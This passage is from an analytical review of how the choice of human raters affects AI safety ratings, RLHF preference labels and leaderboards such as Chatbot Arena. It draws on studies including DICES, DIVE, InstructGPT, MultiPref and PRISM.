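Both parts of the index are chance-corrected coefficients. An index above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. To test whether a value could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters. In the set of 350 conversations, age and gender alone made no significant difference. White men had the highest index, 1.26, but there were only nine of them. They chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for all raters. Agreement was low in every group. Even the most cohesive group, Latina women, had an alpha of just 0.24, so most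 of the disagreement was between people in the same group.

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) created a similar dataset, DIVE, for images that AI systems generated from written prompts. It has ratings from 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. Each person rated about 50 of the 1,000 images on a five-point scale of harm. The probability that a randomly chosen Black rater gave a higher score than a randomly chosen White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women compared with men, it was 0.55. Both gaps were smaller when raters were asked how harmful other people would find the image, with probabilities of 0.53 and 0.52.

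To see how such differences would affect an ordinary evaluation, the researchers simulated panels of five raters. They put raters from one group, such as South Asians, in one pool and everyone else in another. For each image, they drew five ratings from each pool and flagged the image as unsafe if the average exceeded a threshold. They did this 100 times and counted the images that one pool flagged and the other did not in at least half of the repeats.

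Of the 450 images in the bias category, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups of raters each flagged 24 to 28 (5% to 6%) that everyone else passed. White raters passed 17 that everyone else flagged. In each of the three categories (bias, violence and explicit content), women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed.

Counting only images that appear in half of the repeats removes a lot of noise. If both pools had the same probability p of flagging an image, the chance that the first would flag it and the second would pass it is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. But each image has only about six ratings from any one ethnic group, so the simulation keeps drawing nearly the same five people. Some of the 24 to 28 images may reflect those people's opinions more than their group's. Noise can't explain everything, though, because White raters had an equally small pool and showed the opposite pattern.

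*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison, but of social media comments instead of AI outputs. The researchers asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, how offensive they found 4,554 comments in English. Each comment received at least three ratings from every region. Again, people from the same region often disagreed. Alpha was 0.14 among North Americans, and no other region's was higher. Between North Americans and everyone else, it was 0.11. Shared moral values sometimes mattered more than geography. When the researchers grouped raters by their answers to a questionnaire about values such as loyalty and purity, one group had an index of 1.46, higher than any region's, but another had an index of only 0.75.

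Davani and colleagues also list comments that divided the regions evenly. For example, the majority of raters in four regions found a remark about transgender athletes offensive, and the majority in the other four did not. Such splits are weak evidence of cultural differences because a region's majority can be two raters out of three. If each of the 24 raters had tossed a coin, the regions would have split four against four 27% of the time.

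All three datasets contain an unusually large share of contested cases. Rastogi and colleagues prioritised images on which earlier raters had split evenly, Davani and colleagues favoured comments with mid-range toxicity scores, and the DICES conversations came from people who were trying to provoke unsafe replies from a chatbot. The results show that verdicts on contested outputs can depend on who the raters are, but they don't show how many of a chatbot's everyday replies are contested.

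### How often a model is unsafe

Disagreements about individual outputs change the overall percentage rated unsafe only if more of them go one way than the other, as they did in DICES. A trust and safety expert labelled each of the 350 conversations, and a group of five experts checked the labels. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. Experts labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd called them safe, and 4% safe when the crowd called them unsafe. The share of unsafe conversations was therefore 26 percentage points higher according to the experts.

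Experts are sometimes less strict than other raters. Raters trained in a safety policy had already labelled the DIVE images, and by majority vote they called 24% of them unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues found that these policy raters often passed images in the bias category that the more diverse raters considered harmful. The researchers count these images as false negatives, which assumes that the diverse raters were right. They had no demographic information about the policy raters, so they could not tell whether training or background explained the difference.

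Two automatic classifiers, ShieldGemma and LlavaGuard, classified 25% and 34% of the same images as unsafe. The policy raters and both classifiers all agreed on only 60% of the images (51% safe and 9% unsafe). They would have agreed on about 90% if they had differed only in strictness, so groups that rate similar percentages of images unsafe can still disagree a lot about which ones are.

The percentage also depends on the scoring rule. In DICES, one "yes" among 16 questions is enough to rate a conversation unsafe. A rater who answered "yes" by mistake to just 2% of the questions, at random, would rate 28% of safe conversations unsafe, and a longer form would raise that figure. The choice of conversations also affects the percentage. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately included many that earlier raters had labelled unsafe, so the 33% of "unsafe" ratings is not an estimate of how often the chatbot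 gives unsafe responses in normal use.

A rerun can give higher or lower ratings overall, even with the same texts and question. In the rerun of Gabriel and colleagues' study, the share of texts rated acceptable fell by 6 to 9 percentage points for every system, though the systems stayed in nearly the same order. The rerun would not have supported a claim that 75% of a system's texts are acceptable.

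### Whether one model is safer than another

The fluency rankings of scientific definitions held even though raters differed in strictness, but the large safety datasets can't be used to test whether safety rankings would too. All the DICES conversations involve the same chatbot, D3code contains no AI outputs, and the DIVE analysis compares groups of raters instead of image generators. Pandita and colleagues used DICES to simulate comparisons between two systems, but they designed one of the systems to be worse. According to *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), few public datasets contain such detailed safety feedback from different kinds of people.

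Changing the raters can reverse the ranking of two models if the groups are sensitive to different kinds of harm and the models fail in different ways. This is a reason to expect that some comparisons will not replicate. In an invented example, two image generators each produce 1,000 images, and two panels rate them. Both panels flag every violent image, but the first flags 90% of the biased images and the second flags 50%.

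| | Biased images | Violent images | Flagged by first panel | Flagged by second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 | 46 | 30 |
| Model B | 10 | 30 | 39 | 35 |

The first panel would conclude that B is safer, and the second that A is. In DIVE, ethnic groups differed most clearly on bias, so the choice of raters would especially affect a comparison between a model prone to bias and one prone to violence.

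*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared nine chatbots in 810 conversations, with an LLM playing users who had conditions such as depression or psychosis. An LLM judge scored the chatbots for concerning behaviour from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score and Grok 4 the highest. To check the judge, the researchers collected 488 ratings of single exchanges from 27 clinicians. The judge's ratings correlated with an individual clinician's at 0.49, while two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41.

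These figures are less damaging if clinicians' errors are independent, because the errors would then average out across a very large panel. One clinician's ratings would correlate with the panel's average at √0.41, or 0.64. The judge's ratings would correlate with it at 0.49/√0.41, or about 0.77, making the judge a better guide than any single clinician to what clinicians think on average. But if clinicians belong to several schools of thought, the average may not represent any of those schools.

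The ranking of the chatbots comes from the judge's scores, so it doesn't directly show how clinicians would rank them. A psychiatrist on the research team scored a third of the conversations and agreed fairly well with the judge (0.73), but that is one person's opinion.

The judge and the top-ranked chatbot were also both Claude models. To test for favouritism, the team repeated the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as the simulated user and judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.02 to 1.90, still below the 3.02 of the runner-up, GPT-5. But Claude models had run the audit that gave GPT-5 its 3.02, so the two scores come from different judges and comparing them cannot rule out favouritism. The agreement between a Claude judge and a GPT judge is more reassuring, as they gave closely matching scores to the same conversations, with a correlation of 0.91.

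### Disagreement as noise or information

Some researchers treat disagreement between raters as noise that training and a clear policy should remove. Others think it often reflects real differences that a single label hides. In two studies from 2026, clinicians judged how chatbots respond to people in distress, and the results support opposite views.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with three chatbots, with three clinicians rating each conversation. The clinicians trained together and used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts when needed. They also received general feedback after every 30 conversations. Alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians agreed on 336 of 450 judgements (75%).

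Other work on mental health also suggests that specific questions help raters agree. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the same evaluation, credits narrower questions and a fixed order of steps with helping experts and LLM judges reach agreement of at least 0.77. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Raters who were not experts in the field then reached substantial agreement.

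Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four language models on eight aspects of safety and quality. The psychiatrists used the same rubric and instructions, but their agreement was only 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In interviews, they attributed their ratings to different priorities, including avoiding risk, keeping the person engaged and taking account of culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that adding raters would not resolve such differences, and that an average rating may not match any psychiatrist's approach. The same problem would affect models that developers train on averaged ratings or preference labels.

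The two results are compatible. Clinicians can agree that a chatbot didn't ask about suicidal thoughts and still disagree about how harmful that was. Bentley and colleagues' rubric classes the omission as having high potential for harm, so the raters don't have to decide this themselves. Training and a detailed policy therefore move some of the disagreement from the raters to the policy's writers. This helps measurement because a new panel with the same training would probably give similar ratings. But the ratings support only the claim that a response is unsafe under a particular policy, and psychiatrists with other priorities might write a different one. All the clinicians in this study also worked for the same company, which may have made agreement easier.

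Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists could still rank the models similarly despite their low agreement. Some were consistently stricter than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, but each rated all four models. The researchers have published the ratings, so others can check whether the rankings match.

Neither side has a reliable way to tell sincere disagreement from error, a problem that Aroyo and colleagues and Prabhakaran and colleagues both acknowledge. It affects the data because unusually frequent disagreement with everyone else was one of the warning signs that led the DICES team to examine a rater. The team removed people only after inspecting their answers by hand, but a careful rater with unusual opinions was still more likely to be examined.

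DICES and DIVE allow a rough test of whether group differences recur with new raters, because researchers calculated the group association index for both. An asterisk marks values that are statistically significant before correction for the number of tests.

| Group | DICES (conversations) | DIVE (images) |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 1.26* | 1.02 |
| White women | 0.75* | 1.14* |
| Black women | 1.13* | 1.12* |
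| Latina women | 1.20* | 1.03 |
| Asian women | 0.54* | 1.05* (East Asian), 1.15* (South Asian) |

Only the result for Black women is nearly the same in DICES and DIVE. White women agreed less with one another than with outsiders in DICES, but more in DIVE. In DICES, the value for White men was the only one in this table to remain significant after correction, but the effect almost disappeared in DIVE. Some of these changes may be real because the two tasks differ, but the DICES groups contained only 9 to 16 people each. The direction of the average ratings was more consistent. White men leaned towards "safe" in DICES, and in DIVE both men and White raters tended to give lower harm scores.

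## Preference judgements behind alignment claims

Developers use human judgements to train models as well as to rate the safety of their outputs. They collect preference labels, records of which of two responses a rater preferred, and use them to train a model to produce responses that raters like. They then ask raters to compare the trained model with another one. The trained model's win rate, the share of these comparisons it wins, is common evidence that it has become more helpful or harmless.

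### From a choice to a win rate

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built InstructGPT from the language model GPT-3. Contractors wrote example responses, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. Raters then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so each one supplied many preference labels. The team used these labels to train a reward model, which gives every response a score r. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula

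P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

fits the raters' choices as closely as possible. Equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of 1 means that raters choose A about 73% of the time. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust InstructGPT so that its responses earned high scores. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

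The make-up of the panel can decide which response scores higher, even if no rater's opinion changes. Suppose one group of raters chooses A over B 90% of the time and another group only 30%. If the two groups supply equal numbers of labels, A wins 60% of comparisons. If the first group supplies only a fifth of the labels, A wins 42%, and training pushes the model towards responses like B.

The result also depends on the contractors who write the example responses and some of the prompts, and on the researchers who write the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use it.

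InstructGPT's main evaluation used the same raters who had supplied its training labels. They preferred its responses to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons. On its own, this result shows that OpenAI had trained a model to please those particular raters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligns the model with "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and themselves.

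### InstructGPT's held-out raters

Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate panel that had supplied no training data, to see whether other people would share the original raters' preferences. The original panel of about 40 contractors had passed a screening test that favoured people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. The new raters came from the same vendors but did not take the test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original panel and agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time compared with 73%.

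The team tested the reward model in a similar way. They divided the raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels from four, and tested how well it predicted the choices of the fifth, repeating this with each group left out in turn. Accuracy was 72.4% for raters whose labels were in the training data and 69.6% for unseen raters. Guessing would score 50%, so the reward model's advantage over guessing was about one eighth smaller for unseen raters.

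These results make it unlikely that InstructGPT's success depended on the tastes of 40 individuals. But the test was fairly easy, because the gap between the models was very wide and both panels came from the same vendors. Ouyang and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary and call for more study of broader groups of users and of prompts on which people disagree.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

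Most preference datasets don't allow a similar check by outsiders. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, point out that HH, a widely used dataset of helpful and harmless responses, has 169,352 comparisons but only one rater per prompt. Nobody can tell from it how often a second rater would have chosen differently.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found two datasets in which separate groups had judged the same responses. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between six models. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts judged some of the same responses from another six models. To avoid breaking ties within a group, Jha limited the main analysis to comparisons on which each group's members agreed with one another.

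| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Crowdworkers, experts | Authors, recruited experts |
| Comparisons used | 2,885 | 246 |
| Groups gave different verdicts | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Groups chose opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Pairwise rankings of models upheld | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

In MultiPref, crowdworkers and experts gave different verdicts on about half of the comparisons, whether the two models were similar in quality or far apart. They still ranked the models identically, because their disagreements cancelled out in the averages.

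The difference between crowdworkers and experts explains only part of the disagreement. The two experts who judged the same MultiPref comparison disagreed half the time, so a second pair of experts would also have disagreed with some of the first pair's judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that, in two datasets that include questions about safety, even a typical rater treats similar prompts inconsistently. Some labels would therefore change even if the same people repeated the ratings.

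Identical rankings of six models are also weaker evidence than they seem. Switching from experts to crowdworkers moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and one pair of neighbouring models was 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that this pair had a 38% chance of swapping ranks. The table extends the estimate to longer leaderboards with models evenly spread over the same range of win rates. The last column is calculated here from Jha's assumptions.

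| Models | Chance that at least one changes place | Expected share of pairwise rankings upheld |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 95% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 93% |

A new group of raters would almost certainly change the order of a 20-model leaderboard, but mostly by swapping models ranked close together. A claim that one model is far better than another would still hold, though a one-point lead for first place might not.

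### What reaches the trained model

Reward models learn from individual labels, so disagreements that cancel out in a ranking could still affect training. Jha conjectures that they do but did not test this. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on different groups' ratings. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to prompts about gender, many of them provocative. Participants rated the responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then trained separate versions of seven language models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants.

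Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the difference between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 0.046. The choice of group therefore had a small effect. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. The handling of disagreement made a larger difference than gender did, since toxicity fell by only 0.158 when the researchers replaced individual ratings with majority votes.

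The significance tests pooled results across seven models that were all trained on ratings from the same people, so they do not show how much the result would vary with new women and new men. Training models on two random halves of the women's ratings would give a useful comparison. An LLM, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' responses. It matched human experts 85% of the time, but if its toxicity judgements are closer to the women's, its scores would favour the models trained on the women's ratings.

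### Rankings by country, age and topic

PRISM is the best-known attempt to collect preferences from a wider range of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants chose their own topics and used a slider to rate up to four responses to their opening message.

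Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. These are among the largest shifts across many models and groups, so chance probably explains part of them. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, the top ten models were fairly close.

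Rankings also depended on the topic. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly when participants could discuss anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Kirk and colleagues balanced the types of conversation before comparing groups, but people within each type still wrote their own prompts. Two groups with identical tastes could rank the models differently because they asked about different things.

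Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small panel chooses a model for everyone. They drew panels of 10 to 100 people from representative samples in Britain and the United States, let each panel pick the model with its highest average rating, and checked how much other participants liked it. Smaller panels were more likely to make a poor choice. Panels drawn from one group, such as men, tended to choose models that suited people outside the group less well. In the United States, no model was the favourite more than 45% of the time when shown alongside three others, so even a perfectly representative panel would pick a model that most people would not choose.

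A larger successor gives clearer evidence of group differences. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 models, with samples of similar size from 22 groups. On average, a model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the effect of age, since it should have moved the political and ethnic rankings about as much. Participants again chose their own topics, so differences in what older and younger people talked about might explain some of the effect.

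The overall winner was more stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model after adjustment to census data, and it also came first among older participants in both countries. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters, but they have released the data.

Recruiting more varied raters does not help if the responses they compare are all alike. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose among four responses, some written to reflect different values. Preferred values varied widely within every country. By contrast, 21 language models answering the same prompts in English nearly always favoured secular values and self-expression,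 a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

When Zhang and colleagues sampled ordinary responses from a model in sets of four, only 15% of the sets included a response that reflected traditional values. A rater who wanted such a response usually could not choose one, and the preference label would not show this. Asking one model for four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect 233,319 new comparisons from 3,603 people. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can split the raters into panels and compare their verdicts.

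### Leaderboards built on votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website that uses its visitors as raters instead of a recruited panel. A visitor writes a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models, and votes for one response, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site converts the votes into scores with essentially the same formula that reward models use. Its public log for May 2023 to August 2024 contains about 1.8 million votes.

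Collecting many votes greatly reduces the effect of chance, but detecting a narrow lead still takes a very large number. If 51% of all possible votes would favour model A over model B, a study needs about 20,000 independent votes comparing the two to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes with the most influence on the ranking. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing just two changed the top model, so the original leader was effectively tied with its replacement. In MT-Bench, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the top model. Because they chose the most damaging votes, these results don't show how often a new panel would change the winner.

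The votes are not fully independent. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes studied.

Collecting more votes on Chatbot Arena does not change who visits the site or what they ask. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's developers said they expected its users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers interested in language models. When Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to Arena votes, OpenAI's GPT models did much better than they had in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr 7B did worse. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the voters, because PRISM also had more controversial topics and told models to keep responses to 50 words.

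Companies can also train their models to suit the site's visitors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment in which adding Arena conversations to a model's training data significantly raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark whose results closely track the Arena's. A model trained this way could rise in the ranking without improving as much for people who use it differently, and adding more voters of the same kind would only confirm its higher rank.

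To check the quality of the votes, the site's developers had graduate students judge 160 comparisons without knowing how users had voted. The students spent three to five minutes on each and checked facts online. The table shows GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against two weaker models.

| Opponent | Users | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

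Users and students both preferred GPT-4-Turbo, but the students gave it a larger lead. The developers attribute much of the gap to users making mistakes and missing factual errors. *VisionArena* (2024) reports a broader test on a similar site for questions about images, in which four doctoral students judged 516 comparisons. Their ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.87 with the users' ranking. These tests suggest that careful readers would mostly agree with the leaderboard. They provide less evidence about other groups, because graduate students are probably more like the Arena's users than the general public is.

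The Arena's voters also changed over time. Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions had stayed fixed, and 17% of the votes were "both are bad". For a given pair, that share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It rose about as fast when they followed individual voters, so new visitors were not the only cause. Harder prompts did not explain the increase, as far as the recorded data could show. The most likely explanation is that people expected more as they got used to better models.

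Users' preferences between models were steadier. Between January and August 2024, the stronger model's share of votes with a clear winner showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Relative judgements weren't perfectly stable, since the stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes. But a claim that users reject 15% of a model's responses would have gone out of date much faster than a claim that they prefer that model to another.

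### What carries over from the NLP reruns

The ReproHum reruns did not test the preference labels used to train chatbots, so applying their results to alignment is an inference. The table shows where studies of preference data support that inference.

| Condition | Evidence from NLP | Evidence from preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Many raters | More rankings held, though in few experiments | Smaller panels chose worse models more often (Kirk and colleagues) |
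| Relative rating | More rankings held, partly because of larger panels | Preferences stayed steady in 2024 while rejections rose (Chen and colleagues) |
| Wide gap | All wide gaps held in larger panels | InstructGPT's lead held with new raters (Ouyang and colleagues) |
| Different kinds of rater | Translators and crowdworkers often disagreed | Six models kept their order (Jha), but 28 models shifted with age (Petrova and colleagues) |

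Preference judgements are most trustworthy when all of the favourable conditions hold, as they did for InstructGPT. About 40 people made relative judgements, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by a wide margin, and a new panel had the same preference. A third panel from the same vendors would be unlikely to prefer GPT-3. Similar confidence seems reasonable for other large improvements in general helpfulness, even without a published test on held-out raters.

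Leading models are often much closer together, and a narrow win deserves less trust, however many people voted. Alignment ratings also differ from the evaluations that ReproHum repeated because they are used to train models. A panel that misjudges a summariser makes the published ranking wrong but leaves the summariser unchanged. With alignment ratings, reinforcement learning can build a panel's unusual preference into the model, and the same panel would then approve of the result. Ali and colleagues found small effects, which suggest that this is a modest problem for broad demographic groups, but they did not test the effect of how one company trains and instructs its raters.

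That effect could be large. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's original raters, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A panel without this training might choose differently. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models. The companies keep this work private, so outsiders cannot check whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions its raters received. They also cannot rerun the ratings, which is a more basic obstacle than the missing details that held up ReproHum.

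LLM judges can reproduce one panel's preferences in many other evaluations. Jha tested three judges on MultiPref, and all agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The judge with the largest difference matched the crowdworkers on 54% of comparisons and the experts on 47%. But in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges of summaries agreed more with experts on three of four criteria, much as Narayanan found with SummEval. A developer therefore cannot assume that a judge validated against one panel's ratings will represent another panel's preferences.

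Judges also have faults unrelated to the choice of panel. Jha's three judges reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of comparisons when the two responses swapped places. Showing each pair in both orders can reduce this problem, but it would not remove a bias towards one group of raters.

Most of these tests concern general helpfulness, so claims about harmlessness have less support. The Arena's developers say that their votes do not assess safety. Petrova and colleagues asked participants which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, but 65% of the answers were ties, compared with 10% when participants chose an overall winner. Participants probably had little to judge, since few ordinary conversations would lead a model to say anything dangerous. A high win rate in such conversations is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, even if every new panel would confirm it. Prompts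 that invite harmful responses would provide better evidence, but people from different groups disagree about which of those responses are harmful.
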